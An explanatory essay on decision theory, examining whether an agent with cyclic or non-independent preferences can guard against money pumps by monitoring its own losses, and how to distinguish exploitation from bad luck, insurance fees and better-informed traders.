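# Can an agent protect itself from money pumps by monitoring its own losses?

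## What is a money pump, and what does it mean to watch for one?

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that ends with the agent having paid for something it could have kept for free. An agent is anything that has preferences and acts on them, such as a person, a family, a firm or a country. The exploiter is whoever proposes the trades and collects the payments. Decision theorists, who study how an agent should choose given what it wants and believes, have mostly used money pumps to test preferences. They argue that if a set of preferences would lead someone to hand over money for nothing, the preferences must be at fault. But a person who keeps losing money this way would probably notice and stop.

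The first example comes from Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes's *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (1955), which credits Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation with the inspiration. A department head offers Mr. S. three jobs. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, contract B an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C an assistant professorship at $6,000. Mr. S. prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the higher rank outweighs a $500 difference in pay. But he prefers C to A, because the $1,000 difference outweighs rank.

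Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells the story with a dean who wants $20 for each change of contract. The candidate arrives with contract A. He pays $20 to exchange it for C, which he prefers, then $20 to exchange C for B, and then $20 to exchange B for A. He now holds the contract he came in with and has $60 less, and the dean is already nodding towards contract C. (In the 1955 version the price is $25, and the story breaks off as the department head proposes the third exchange.)

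Preferences that form a loop like this are cyclic. Davidson and his co-authors object to them before any money changes hands. They suggest that a rational chooser picks an option only if he prefers no other to it. Mr. S. has no such option, since whichever job he takes, he prefers another. Davidson and his co-authors also think it more plausible to treat a preference as a disposition that lasts over time, with particular choices as evidence for it. So the three exchanges do not quite prove that Mr. S.'s preferences are cyclic. If he had changed his mind about A and C after his first two choices, they would reconsider their judgment of him.

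A money pump is a series of trades, while a money-pump argument is an argument that rationality requires preferences to meet some condition. In Gustafsson's definition, such an argument shows that an otherwise rational agent who violates the condition would, in some possible situation, pay for what it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what decisions it would face. The argument doesn't depend on how likely an agent is to meet someone who would exploit it this way, but that likelihood matters a good deal to an agent deciding whether to take precautions.

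### Expected utility theory

The requirements that Gustafsson defends in this way add up to expected utility theory, according to which an agent should rank its options by the probability-weighted average of the utilities of their outcomes. Call a probability distribution over outcomes a prospect. An agent conforms to the theory if there is some function *u*, giving each outcome a number, such that the agent likes prospect X at least as much as prospect Y exactly when

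Σ p(o in X) · u(o) ≥ Σ p(o in Y) · u(o),

where each sum runs over all the possible outcomes o. For prospects with finitely many possible outcomes, four axioms guarantee that such a function exists:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, the agent likes at least one as much as the other. Someone who can neither rank an apple against an orange nor call them equally good violates it.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z. Mr. S. violates it.
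- Independence: mixing the same chance of some third prospect into two others does not change which of the two the agent prefers.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other gamble between them. Someone who would accept no risk of sudden death, however tiny, for a second candy bar violates it.

Independence is the least obvious of these, and many people's preferences seem to break it. Gustafsson's example is someone who prefers $1 million for certain to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, because she does not want to risk getting nothing. She also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because now she may get nothing either way and $3 million is the better prize. Both preferences sound reasonable, but the second pair of options is the first pair with a one-in-three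 chance of nothing mixed into each option.

No utility function fits her preferences. If getting nothing has a utility of zero, her first preference requires u($1M) > ½u($3M). Her second requires ⅓u($3M) > ⅔u($1M), and multiplying both sides by 3/2 gives ½u($3M) > u($1M), which contradicts the first.

### Strong and weak pumps

Mr. S. and the woman with the lotteries are vulnerable to different kinds of money pump. The distinction comes from *Money pumping* (Armstrong, 2009), a post on the discussion site LessWrong.

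A strong money pump returns the agent to exactly what it held at the start, minus the payment, before any lottery is resolved, so the exploiter can repeat it immediately. The dean's scheme is a strong pump. At $60 a round, 83 rounds would bring in $4,980, all but $20 of the full professor's salary.

The agent need not gain from every trade. Armstrong allows trades to which the agent is indifferent, as long as it wants to make at least one, since that is the one the exploiter charges for. In another of Gustafsson's examples, a coffee drinker cares only about taste. She cannot tell one lump of sugar from two, or two from three, but she can tell one from three, and she prefers three. An exploiter swaps her three-lump cup for a two-lump cup, then swaps that for a one-lump cup, and she objects to neither swap. He then charges her a penny to get the three-lump cup back.

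A weak money pump leaves the agent where it would have been without trading, minus what it paid, with some lotteries resolved along the way. Armstrong gives a general recipe for such pumps, and the lottery preferences above fit it. Suppose the woman holds a ticket with a two-in-three chance of $1 million. Before the draw, the exploiter offers her a binding contract for $1. If the ticket wins, she will get a coin toss for $3 million instead of the $1 million. The contract turns her ticket into a one-in-three chance of $3 million, which she prefers, so she signs. Then the draw takes place.

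If the ticket loses, she has nothing, as she would have had anyway, and she is $1 down. If it wins, she faces a coin toss for $3 million and would much rather have $1 million for certain, so she pays the exploiter another $1 to undo the contract. Nobody ever tosses the coin. (The dollar stands for whatever small sum she is willing to pay. Gustafsson takes it as a requirement of rationality that someone who prefers one thing to another would give up at least some tiny amount to get it.)

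The exploiter cannot repeat this immediately because the draw is over. He has to wait until she holds another ticket, which Armstrong notes might never happen or might happen regularly.

To detect a pump, an agent has to compare what it has with the no-trade baseline, meaning what it would now have if it had refused every trade. In the lottery case, if the woman's ticket wins, she goes home $999,998 richer, but the exploiter has still pumped her because she would have had even more without the trades. In a strong pump the baseline is simply what the agent started with, but in a weak pump the agent has to work out how its original lotteries would have paid.

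Armstrong's main claim is that each kind of pump corresponds to an axiom. He assumes an agent whose preferences are complete, continuous, and consistent (they do not flip with the wording of an offer). Such an agent is immune to strong pumps if and only if its preferences are transitive. This is because a strong pump needs a chain of holdings that leads back to its start, where the agent likes each holding at least as much as the one before and likes at least one of them more. Such a chain exists exactly when the agent's preferences are not transitive.

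If the agent's preferences are transitive as well, it is immune to weak pumps if and only if they satisfy independence. Suppose that an agent with independent preferences swaps one lottery for another that it prefers. Then, on at least one result of the draw, it must end up with something it strictly prefers to what it would otherwise have had. From there no acceptable trade leads back to the baseline, so the exploiter cannot be sure of completing the pump. Where independence fails, the recipe with the ticket goes through. (Armstrong added later that continuity is not needed to show that violators can fall to a weak pump.)

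How much this establishes depends on the agent. The proofs concern an agent that judges each offer separately as it arrives, and Armstrong himself notes that an agent whose preferences violate independence can look ahead, foresee the pump and compensate. He assumes completeness, while Gustafsson argues that agents with incomplete preferences can also be pumped. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes that any theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid exploitation. Still, for agents that trade one step at a time, matching transitivity with strong pumps and independence with weak ones seems sound, and it is a useful guide to what an agent with unusual preferences has to worry about.

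### The proposal to keep watch

Commenters on Armstrong's post discussed whether an agent could guard against money pumps by watching its losses. One expected somebody to defend bad preferences by saying "I'd catch on after a round or two" and would then stop talking to the exploiter, but thought this defence fails because several exploiters could take turns. Someone replied with what they called a more nuanced approach, in which "some form of reflectivity" looks at whether one is losing money in general and tries to work out whether a money pump, run by one person or a group, is the cause.

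The one-sentence proposal changes what the agent watches. An agent that relies on noticing the exploitation after a round or two watches a particular trading partner, whereas the agent in the reply watches its own account, whoever it trades with. A loss monitor is a procedure of this sort, in which the agent records its overall results, judges whether someone is exploiting it, and changes its trading if so. The reply includes the recording and the judging, but leaves open how the agent should judge and what it should do once it concludes that it is being pumped. Armstrong drew a different conclusion from the discussion, that repeated attempts at exploitation push agents towards expected utility theory.

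It can be hard to judge whether a loss comes from a money pump, since people also lose money in other ways. One commenter on the post proposed fund managers as a real-life example of a pump, because clients pay them large fees without knowing that they might have done better by themselves. Another objected that such a manager profits from the clients' ignorance, not from anything odd about their preferences, and that losing money through false beliefs is "just bad trading". Gustafsson similarly argues that a pump counts against someone's preferences only if the exploiter doesn't rely on knowledge that the victim lacks, because losing to a better-informed trader need not be a sign of irrationality.

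The agent in a money-pump argument knows the whole series of offers before it starts, so it can work out where the trades will lead and has less need to study its past results. A loss monitor is most useful to an agent that does not know what the next offer will be or who will make it, and so has little to guide it except its past results.

### Looking ahead, binding oneself and looking back

A loss monitor has two older rivals, and it is easiest to see the differences by giving each defence in turn to Mr. S.

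Suppose Mr. S. knows that the dean will make exactly three offers: C for A, then B for C, then A for B, at $20 each. He can use backward induction, which means predicting his later choices and using those predictions to make the current one. If he accepted the second offer, he would hold B at the third and pay to swap it for A, ending up with A and $60 poorer. If he refused the second offer, he would keep C and be only $20 poorer. He prefers that, so he would refuse. Accepting the first offer therefore means ending up with C for $20, which he prefers to keeping A. He accepts it and refuses the next, so he pays only once, for something he wanted. Foresight protects him from the standard pump, though Gustafsson constructs others that work on agents who look ahead. It also requires Mr. S. to know which offers are coming. If the dean can keep inventing new ones, there is no last choice from which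 to start the reasoning.

A resolute agent protects itself by keeping to a plan it has adopted, even where it would otherwise choose differently. Mr. S. could decide on his way in to keep contract A whatever the dean proposes, and then do so. He would not need to predict his later choices. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and thinks none of them is a plausible answer to money-pump arguments. On the most straightforward version, Mr. S. would refuse contract C even though, all things considered, he would prefer to take it. Gustafsson holds that it is irrational to choose against the preference one has at the time.

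With a loss monitor, Mr. S. doesn't need a forecast or a plan about which contract to keep. After trading once round the ring, he finds that he holds contract A again and is $60 poorer, concludes that the dean is exploiting him, and refuses the next offer. He can detect the exploitation only after he has lost money. His losses also haven't changed his preferences among the three jobs. He still prefers C to A, and the dean is still offering C for $20, so to refuse he must count the cost of past trades against a trade that his preferences favour.

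## Which money pumps can an agent stop by noticing its losses?

In *Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps* (1986), the philosopher Frederic Schick pointed out that someone with cyclic preferences does not have to keep trading with the exploiter. Such a person need not "act as if he wore blinders", and once he sees what is going on he may "refuse to pay for any further deals". Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), and Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014), take Schick to mean an agent with foresight, which works out where the trades will lead before accepting any of them. But the reply also applies to an agent that doesn't look ahead and only realizes what is happening partway through.

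Noticing the losses partway through works well against a strong pump that the exploiter keeps repeating. If the agent loses d dollars per round and takes k rounds to notice, it loses k × d dollars and then stops. At the dean's prices, Mr. S. loses $60 if he notices after one round and $600 if he needs ten. The dean could charge more, but no more for each exchange than Mr. S. is willing to pay.

Mr. S. can't avoid the cost of the first round by monitoring his losses, however quickly he notices them. After the first exchange he holds contract C, which he prefers to A even at a price of $20, so he has no loss to notice. After the second he holds B and is $40 poorer. He is already worse off than if he had refused both offers, because he would still have A, which he prefers to B. But he would rather pay another $20 for A than stop with B. By his own preferences, he does best to finish the round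 and refuse every offer after it.

An agent can also limit its losses without refusing any trades. In Dougherty's example, the exploiter is an ice-cream seller, Mr Whippee, who lets his customer Jones name her own price for one of the trades in each round. If she paid $1 in the first round and half as much in each later round, she could trade forever and her total loss would never reach $2. Dougherty credits this point to Caspar Hare and prevents this strategy by having Mr Whippee hold Jones to her original price.

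### Foresight and the standard pump

An agent that knows which offers are coming can avoid even the first round, as Mr. S. did when he used backward induction to take the dean's first offer and refuse the second. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) presents a pump that requires payment only for the last of its three exchanges, because the other payments are superfluous. An agent that uses backward induction then gets C without paying, so a loss monitor would detect no loss.

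Rabinowicz shows that this protection extends to rings with any number of options and any number of rounds, as long as a refusal ends the dealing. The agent correctly foresees what it will end up with if it accepts the first offer, and it accepts only if it prefers that to what it has.

### The Upfront Money Pump

Foresight no longer helps if the exploiter asks for the payment first. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call this arrangement the Upfront Money Pump. The offers come in reverse order, and the dealing ends as soon as the agent accepts one. Suppose Mr. S. holds contract A and the dean announces three offers on these terms.

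| Offer | If Mr. S. accepts | If he refuses | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay $20 and keep A | A, $20 poorer | He expects to end up with B | Accepts |
| 2. Swap A for B, free | B | He expects to end up with C | Would accept |
| 3. Swap A for C, free | C | A | Would accept |

Mr. S. reasons from the bottom of the table upwards. At the third offer he would take C, because he prefers it to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave him with C, so he would take B, because he prefers B to C. Refusing the first offer would then leave him with B, and he would rather pay $20 and have A than have B (in the original story he pays the dean $20 to move from B to A). So he pays the $20 and keeps A, the contract he started with. He could have kept it for nothing by refusing all three offers, but he knows that he would not refuse C at the third.

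When Mr. S. pays, he has made no earlier trade, so there is no loss for a monitor to detect. After he pays, there is no later trade for him to refuse. Knowing in advance that he has a monitor would not help him either. If he turned down the first offer, he would reach the second without a loss, so the monitor would not be triggered and he would still take B.

The payment can be large. Suppose that, however much the options cost, the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A as long as the preferred option costs only one cent more. Then the exploiter can raise the payment by one cent with each offer added to the start of the list. At the last offer, the agent would pay one cent for C rather than keep A for nothing. One offer earlier, it would pay two cents for B rather than one cent for C, and before that it would pay three cents for A. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz extend the list to 100,000,002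 offers, the first of which is to keep A for $1,000,000.02. The agent accepts that offer, so the exploiter doesn't have to make any of the others.

This "ruinous" version works only on an agent whose preferences stay the same however much they cost, and few people have such preferences. If Mr. S. would stop caring about rank once it cost him $500, the dean could not usefully start by asking for more than about $500. But the exploiter can still take everything up to the agent's limit in a single payment, so a monitor that reacts only after a bad result will react too late.

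An agent might do better by checking the offers it receives than by monitoring its losses. A rule against paying for what one already has would rule out the dean's first offer. *Money-Pump Arguments* discusses a more general rule, called self-regulation, which requires an agent to avoid, if it can, any choice that may lead to an outcome it would not have picked from all those available at the start. Mr. S. would not have picked A at a cost of $20 when he could have A for free, so the rule forbids paying.

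Gustafsson replies that the argument for paying still applies to such an agent, and also designs a pump that self-regulation does not block. The agent holds a ticket with equal chances of A, B and C. The exploiter asks for a small fee to go away. If the agent refuses, he will wait for the draw and then offer to swap the option it drew for one it prefers, for a larger fee. The agent knows it would accept, so refusing would give it the same equal chances but make it pay more. Neither choice leads to an outcome it would have picked at the start, so self-regulation forbids neither. The agent pays the small fee, and here too the whole loss comes at the first choice.

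A record is more useful if it lasts beyond a single encounter. Suppose the dean makes his three upfront offers again every year. By the second year, Mr. S. can see that he has paid $20 and received nothing. To avoid losing again, he has to refuse all three offers, including a free swap to a contract he prefers. If he refused only the fee, he would go on to accept B, which he likes less than paying $20 and having A. Refusing all three violates decision-tree separability, the principle that only what an agent can still reach should matter to its choice. But if he does refuse them, the dean collects $20 once instead of every year. An exploiter who expects this will try to take as much as he can the first time.

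### Why the agent has to know what is coming

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz give their agent full knowledge of the offers because the argument against cyclic preferences requires it. A loss to a better-informed trader would not count against the agent's preferences, so Rabinowicz requires the agent to know at least as much as the exploiter, including any definite plan the exploiter is following. Briggs proposed a slightly different condition in 2010, cited in a footnote in *Money-Pump Arguments*, under which the exploiter only has to behave as the agent expects.

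A loss monitor is meant for an agent that lacks this knowledge, and such an agent is at little risk from the Upfront Money Pump. Suppose Mr. S. judges each of the dean's offers as if it were the last. He will not pay $20 for a contract he already holds, and he will not swap A for B, because he prefers A. He then swaps A for C, which he likes better, and pays nothing. In the standard pump, by contrast, a shortsighted Mr. S. pays, while a farsighted one gets C for free. The dean could try to make the upfront pump work by announcing his plan, but Mr. S. would have to believe that the later offers were coming.

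The money-pump argument concerns fully informed agents, while the loss monitor protects uninformed ones, so they address different problems. A pump that defeats every monitor can be a good argument against cyclic preferences and still pose little danger to someone who has them. How well a monitor works in practice does not affect the strength of the argument.

The size of the loss also matters to whether an agent should monitor its losses, but not to whether being money-pumped shows that it is irrational. Burros objected in 1974 that a money pump need only cost its victim a negligible amount. Schick answered that any payment for something the agent could have kept for free is enough for the argument, and Gustafsson agrees, because the exploitation itself signals irrationality. But Burros's objection does apply to monitoring, since a pump that takes a penny a year is not worth watching for.

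Etchart suggested in 2002 that competition among exploiters would bring the price down. Gustafsson replies that competition would reduce each exploiter's profit, but the victims would still lose their money. If that is right, a victim would probably lose money through many small payments to different people, and would be likely to notice only by keeping a record of its overall results.

### The persistent exploiter

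In 1997, well before the upfront version, Rabinowicz found a pump that works on agents with foresight. Its exploiter is persistent, so if the agent refuses an offer, he makes it again at the next stage. Suppose the dean and Mr. S. have exactly three meetings and each exchange costs $20. At every meeting, the dean offers Mr. S. the contract that Mr. S. prefers to the one he holds.

Mr. S. will accept the third offer whatever he holds, since no more offers will follow. He will also accept the second. If he accepted the first, he now holds C, and accepting again will lead to A at a total cost of $60, while refusing will lead to B for $40. He prefers A for $60. If he refused the first, he still holds A, and accepting will lead to B for $40, while refusing will lead to C for $20. He prefers B for $40. So at the first meeting, accepting will lead to A for $60 and refusing to B for $40. He prefers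 A for $60, so he accepts and makes all three exchanges.

Rabinowicz shows that the same happens with any number of stages. If Mr. S. expects to accept every later offer, refusing now would only mean that he makes one fewer exchange and finishes one step further back in the ring, with something he likes less.

This Mr. S. would learn nothing new from a record of his losses, because he foresaw every payment. With only three meetings, the record could not save him any money either, because once he is worse off than the baseline, his best option is to finish the round. But over 300 meetings he would go round the ring 100 times and pay $6,000. A monitor that made him refuse every offer after the first round would save him $5,940, though it would override his preferences.

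It is disputable whether Mr. S. has to accept the first offer in this pump. To use backward induction, he must predict what he would do at the second meeting if he still held A. But he could be in that position only if he had refused the first offer, which is a mistake according to backward induction. Having made one mistake, he might expect to make others. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a pattern of expected mistakes under which accepting the first offer would leave him with C and refusing it would leave him with B. Since he prefers B to C, he should then refuse.

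Gustafsson and Rabinowicz designed the upfront pump to avoid this difficulty. They assume only that an agent who has chosen rationally so far will stay rational and trusts itself to do so. Suppose it were rational for Mr. S. to refuse the dean's first upfront offer. He would then still trust himself at the second. If refusing that one were also rational, he would expect to take C at the third. But he prefers B to C, so refusing the second offer cannot be rational, and he would take B. Since he would rather pay $20 for A than have B, refusing the first offer was not rational either.

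Rabinowicz's *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (2001) raises the same difficulty with a problem in which the agent pays nothing. The agent is offered A, then B, then C, and can stop by accepting any of them. If it turns down all three, it gets A plus some extra money. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A plus the extra money accepts A immediately. Because it pays nothing, a monitor that checks only for payments would not detect that it gave up the extra money. Gustafsson does not count this as exploitation, partly because some infinite series of offers force even agents with faultless preferences to pass up a sure gain.

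Rabinowicz also describes a pump in which nobody has cyclic preferences. A wife prefers y to x and x to z, while her husband prefers z to y, and they share their property. An exploiter sells the wife y for x, the husband z for y, and the wife x for z, charging them each time. Each has made only trades they wanted, and both may know exactly what is going on, but the couple is back with x and has paid three times. This seems to me a promising case for a monitor, because the couple could see the loss in their joint account, though not in either person's own trades, and could refuse to repeat the cycle.

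*Levi on money pumps and diachronic dutch books* states in its abstract that a logically competent agent can be exploited only if it decides matters one by one instead of all together. Deciding everything together can be demanding, especially when the opportunities are spread over time. A shared record is a less demanding but partial substitute.

### A pump that needs no backward induction

Dougherty avoids the dispute about backward induction by having Jones start with more ice cream, a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate. However much she has, she prefers a pint of strawberry to a pint of vanilla plus a little money, and likewise chocolate to strawberry and vanilla to chocolate. Mr Whippee offers to replace a pint of vanilla with strawberry, then a pint of strawberry with chocolate, then a pint of chocolate with vanilla, charging a small amount each time.

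Jones does better by her own preferences to accept each trade, whatever she does about the other two. Suppose she is going to accept the second and third. If she also accepts the first, she ends up with one pint of each flavour and less money. If she refuses it, she ends up with two pints of vanilla, one of chocolate and all her money. She prefers the first outcome because she would rather have a pint of strawberry than a pint of vanilla and the payment. The same is true for every other combination of later choices. So she accepts all three trades and pays for the ice cream she already had.

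Jones finishes with her original three pints, so Mr Whippee can start again, but a record of her losses would limit them to the first round of trades. A monitor might also undermine the argument that she should accept the trades. Dougherty assumes that her choices do not influence one another, and suggests that this holds if her preferences stay fixed and she decides each trade on her preferences alone. An agent with a loss monitor does not decide that way, because what it has already lost affects what it will accept. Dougherty gives an extreme case in which accepting the first trade would cause Jones to accept the rest, and refusing it would cause her to refuse the rest. She should then refuse, because accepting would lead her to lose money and end up with the same pints.

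The pump also works in fewer cases than the others, because it needs goods that come in interchangeable units and fails against someone whose preferences are cyclic for single pints but not once he has two or more. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz add that the choices may not be independent even if the agent's preferences stay fixed, since one choice could affect how rationally he makes the next.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also discuss a pump by John Cantwell that doesn't rely on backward induction. Whatever the agent chooses first, it ends up paying for something it could have had for free, though not necessarily for what it started with. An agent that starts with A might end up with C minus a small payment, which it prefers to A. It has then gained relative to the no-trade baseline, so a monitor would rightly raise no alarm, and they doubt that anyone has exploited it.

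### Agents that dislike ambiguity

An upfront pump can also exploit an agent whose preferences are not cyclic. *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson 2026) constructs one for agents whose preferences are complete and transitive but who dislike ambiguity, so they would rather bet where they know the chances. Suppose someone will draw one ball from each of two urns of red and black balls. The agent knows that half the balls in the "known" urn are red, but has no idea of the mixture in the "unknown" urn. An ambiguity-averse agent prefers a ticket that pays $100 if the ball from the known urn is red to one that pays $100 if the ball from the unknown urn is red, and likewise for black.

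Now suppose that before the tickets pay out, someone will announce whether the two balls match in colour. If they match, the two red tickets pay in exactly the same cases, so the agent will be indifferent between them. If they differ, there are two possibilities:

- The agent likes the unknown-urn red ticket at least as much as the known-urn one. Then whatever the announcement, it will lose its present preference for the known-urn red ticket.
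- The agent still prefers the known-urn red ticket. When the balls differ, that ticket pays exactly when the unknown-urn black ticket does, and the unknown-urn red ticket pays exactly when the known-urn black one does. So the agent must now prefer the unknown-urn black ticket to the known-urn black one, and its present preference between the black tickets is the one that it will lose.

Either way, there is a pair of tickets for which the agent can foresee that its preference will disappear or reverse, whichever announcement it hears. Suppose it is the red pair. The agent holds the known-urn ticket with a 10-cent charge attached, which it still prefers to the unknown-urn ticket without a charge. The exploiter offers to go away for another 10 cents. If the agent refuses, it will hear the announcement and then be offered a swap for the unknown-urn ticket. It knows it would accept, because by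 then the unknown-urn ticket will seem at least as good and carries no charge. It would now rather pay the extra 10 cents than end up with that ticket, so it pays. In effect, it has paid to avoid hearing the announcement, although it could have kept its ticket by refusing both offers.

The agent pays before it has lost or learned anything, so a record of its losses could help only in later encounters. In Armstrong's terms this is a strong pump, because before anyone reveals a ball, the agent has paid a fee and is back to holding the ticket it started with. This does not contradict his proof that transitive preferences protect against strong pumps. The proof concerns agents that judge each offer separately, and such an agent would refuse to pay for a ticket it already has, but Elga and Gustafsson assume an agent that knows its whole situation and looks ahead.

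Another pump exploits agents that do not look ahead. The agent starts with the unknown-urn ticket and a small bonus. It trades both for the known-urn ticket and pays a small charge, because it prefers this deal at the time. After the announcement, it swaps back to the unknown-urn ticket without recovering the bonus. A monitor can detect this loss without working out how any lottery would have paid, because the agent holds the same ticket as before and has less money whichever balls are drawn. It is then too late to avoid this loss, but the agent can refuse the first swap the next time someone offers it a pair of urns.

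## How can an agent tell bad luck from exploitation?

Mr. S. can recognise the dean's scheme because he ends up with his original contract and less money. Most losses are harder to interpret. An agent that has lost money over a series of trades may have had bad luck, paid for something useful such as insurance, traded with someone better informed, or been exploited. If it treats every loss as exploitation, it will cancel its insurance, and if it treats every loss as bad luck, it will never stop a pump.

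### Four causes of a loss

An agent can lose money by chance without being exploited. For example, someone who bets $1 on a fair coin 100 times will finish at least $10 down about 18% of the time.

A fee for a real service is easier to confuse with a pump. In the comments on *Money pumping*, Armstrong considers someone who pays to avoid uncertainty because it makes her nervous. He thinks one could describe the seller either as weakly money-pumping her or as relieving her of worry. Most people, he observes, feel at the time that they are buying a service and feel afterwards that he pumped them, especially if he does it repeatedly. A commenter replied that this service already has a name, insurance. Its customers keep making bets that they regret in hindsight but that made sense when they made them. (An actuary objected to the word "bet", since a bet introduces a risk and insurance removes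 one.)

Suppose a household owns $100,000, of which $90,000 is a house with a 1-in-100 chance of burning down in any year. An insurer covers the house for $1,200 a year and pays out $900 a year on average, so the household loses $300 a year on average to the insurer. *Weird Things About Money*, another LessWrong post, discusses this kind of sale as one between a seller who cares about average money and a buyer who cares about long-run growth. Long-run growth depends on the average yearly change in the logarithm of wealth, which is 0.01 × ln(0.1) ≈ −0.023 without insurance and ln(0.988) ≈ −0.012 with it. If the household faced the same proportional risk every year, its wealth would shrink in the long run by about 2.3% a year without the policy and 1.2% with it. So both sides can gain, even though the buyer loses money on average.

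This depends on the size of the risk. One commenter thought most insurance is a bad deal over a lifetime, except for cover against major disasters. The same calculation supports his view for small items. This household's wealth would grow more slowly if it paid $80 to insure a $500 phone that it had a 1-in-10 chance of losing.

About 90% of such households will go ten years without a fire, and each will then be $12,000 below the no-trade baseline. So falling below the baseline doesn't prove that an agent has been pumped. To tell bad luck from exploitation, the household has to consider results that didn't happen. If the house had burned down in the first year, the policy would have left it $88,800 better off. No result would leave the woman with the lottery ticket better off, because she is $1 below her baseline if the ticket loses and $2 below if it wins.

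A better-informed partner can sell much the same contract as an honest insurer. Another commenter on Armstrong's post assumed that any exchange had some chance of going wrong, say 10%, and so turned down trades that offered only a small improvement. Armstrong replied that if the 10% was inaccurate, he could sell the commenter a guarantee against failure, good for a hundred trades. The guarantee would be a service if the buyer really faced that risk, but a buyer who only imagined it would be paying for nothing. Armstrong calls this a sort of arbitrage, even if it is not technically a money pump. The buyer's own records would eventually reveal the mistake, because if one trade in ten really failed, the chance of a hundred trades without a failure would be about 1 in 38,000.

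| Cause of the loss | Could the trades have left the agent above the no-trade baseline? | Are its probabilities accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Yes | Yes |
| Fee for a service such as insurance | Yes, if the disaster had happened | Yes |
| Better-informed partner | Usually, but less often than it believes | No |
| Money pump | No, whatever the draw | Yes |

An agent can answer the question in the middle column by keeping accounts, but it needs statistics for the one on the right.

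Real cases can be hard to place in the table because where they belong depends on what counts as part of the outcome. If the woman with the ticket enjoyed hoping for $3 million between signing the contract and the draw, she got something for her first dollar. It is harder to say what she got for her second dollar, which only undid the contract.

### Choosing the baseline

A commenter on Armstrong's post asked whether most regrettable decisions would count as weak money pumps. They would if the agent compared its results with the best it could have done in hindsight, since nearly every choice falls short of that. The no-trade baseline is less demanding. A man who sells a share the day before it doubles will regret it and fall below his no-trade baseline, but if the share had halved instead, the sale would have left him above it.

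Comparing results with what the agent held at the start causes a different problem, because a rising market can hide a loss. The commenter who proposed fund managers as real-life money pumpers thought that ordinary gains disguise the pump, since a manager can take credit for them. Suppose a client hands over shares worth $100,000, the market rises by 7%, and the manager takes a $2,000 fee. The client's account grows to $105,000, so he has no obvious reason to complain, but he would have had $107,000 if he had kept the shares. If he had instead handed over cash from a savings account that paid 2%, his baseline would be $102,000 and the manager would have left him $3,000 better off.

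A strong pump is the easiest to detect. The agent looks through its accounts for an earlier time when it held exactly the same goods and more money. No lottery has paid out in between, so luck cannot explain the loss, and the agent does not need statistics. It only has to check that it got nothing of value along the way. For example, a man who pays to trade his winter coat for a summer jacket every spring, and pays to trade back every autumn, ends each year with the same coat and less money, but he has had the use of a jacket all summer.

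In a weak pump, the ups and downs of the lotteries can hide the fee. Suppose an exploiter takes $1 per round from an agent whose lotteries have a standard deviation of $100, meaning that a typical result falls about $100 above or below the average. Suppose also that the agent knows what its lotteries should pay on average. After n rounds, the average of its results has a standard error (the typical size of its chance variation) of 100/√n dollars. For the $1 fee to amount to two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously, n must satisfy

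1 = 2 × 100/√n, so √n = 200 and n = 40,000.

By then the agent has paid $40,000. It will still fail to notice the exploitation about half the time, because the measured shortfall will by chance be below two standard errors.

The agent can avoid nearly all of this by comparing its results with the no-trade baseline on the same draws. The lottery's payout is the same in both, so subtracting one from the other cancels out the luck and leaves the fee, which is $1 in every round, starting with the first.

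An imperfect baseline is still useful. A fee of f dollars per round reaches two standard errors after (2s/f)² rounds, where s is the standard deviation of the remaining noise. If the agent can estimate what it would have had to within about $5, it needs 100 rounds instead of 40,000. The same formula applies to the fund manager if his client tries to infer the fee from returns instead of reading it in the contract. If yearly returns have a standard deviation of 15%, a client who looks only at his own returns needs 225 years to detect a 2% fee. Comparing them with a market index that his fund follows to within 5% a year cuts this to 25 years.

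### When the agent can know the baseline

To make this comparison, the agent needs to know what it held before it began to trade and how those holdings would have turned out. Both are easy for the woman with the ticket to know. The draw takes place whether or not she signs the contract, and everyone can see which tickets won. Likewise, an investor can look up the price of a share he has sold, and a household knows whether its house burned down.

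Sometimes the agent never learns how the rejected option would have turned out. Someone who turns down a job will not learn how it would have gone. If an agent swaps one lottery ticket for another and the organiser then cancels the first draw, nobody will know what the old ticket would have paid. The agent's trades can also change the results. A large investor who sells shares may push their price down, so the price he sees afterwards isn't the one he would have seen had he kept them.

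Even an agent that knows its baseline exactly may not be able to tell bad luck from exploitation if the trade itself is a gamble. A man who bets $1 knows he would still have the dollar if he had refused. If he is $10 down after a hundred bets, he knows how far he is below his baseline, but not whether he was unlucky or exploited.

In all these cases, the agent can compare its results with its own expectations. The woman can't find out how the other job would have gone, but she can check whether the one she took has turned out as well as she had reason to expect when she chose it. By making this comparison, the agent tests the probabilities it relied on when accepting the trades.

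### Betting against one's own beliefs

Suppose the dean offers Mr. S. a series of even-money $1 bets on whether the next visitor to the office will be a student or a member of staff. The dean picks a side each time and Mr. S. takes the other. Mr. S. thinks students and staff are equally likely, so he considers the bets fair. But the dean has seen part of the appointments diary, so Mr. S. wins only 45% of the time.

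Shafer (2021), in *Testing by betting*, proposes testing a probability by betting against it. The tester starts with $1 and never stakes more than he has. If he multiplies his money by a large factor, that factor measures the evidence against the probability. The money can be imaginary, but he must choose each bet before he sees the outcome.

Mr. S. can run such a test on himself, assuming he can coherently doubt his own probabilities. While he bets with the dean, he tracks an imaginary wealth that starts at 1. He multiplies it by 1.1 each time he loses a real bet and by 0.9 each time he wins one. If his real bets are fair, the imaginary betting is fair too, because the average multiplier is ½ × 1.1 + ½ × 0.9 = 1.

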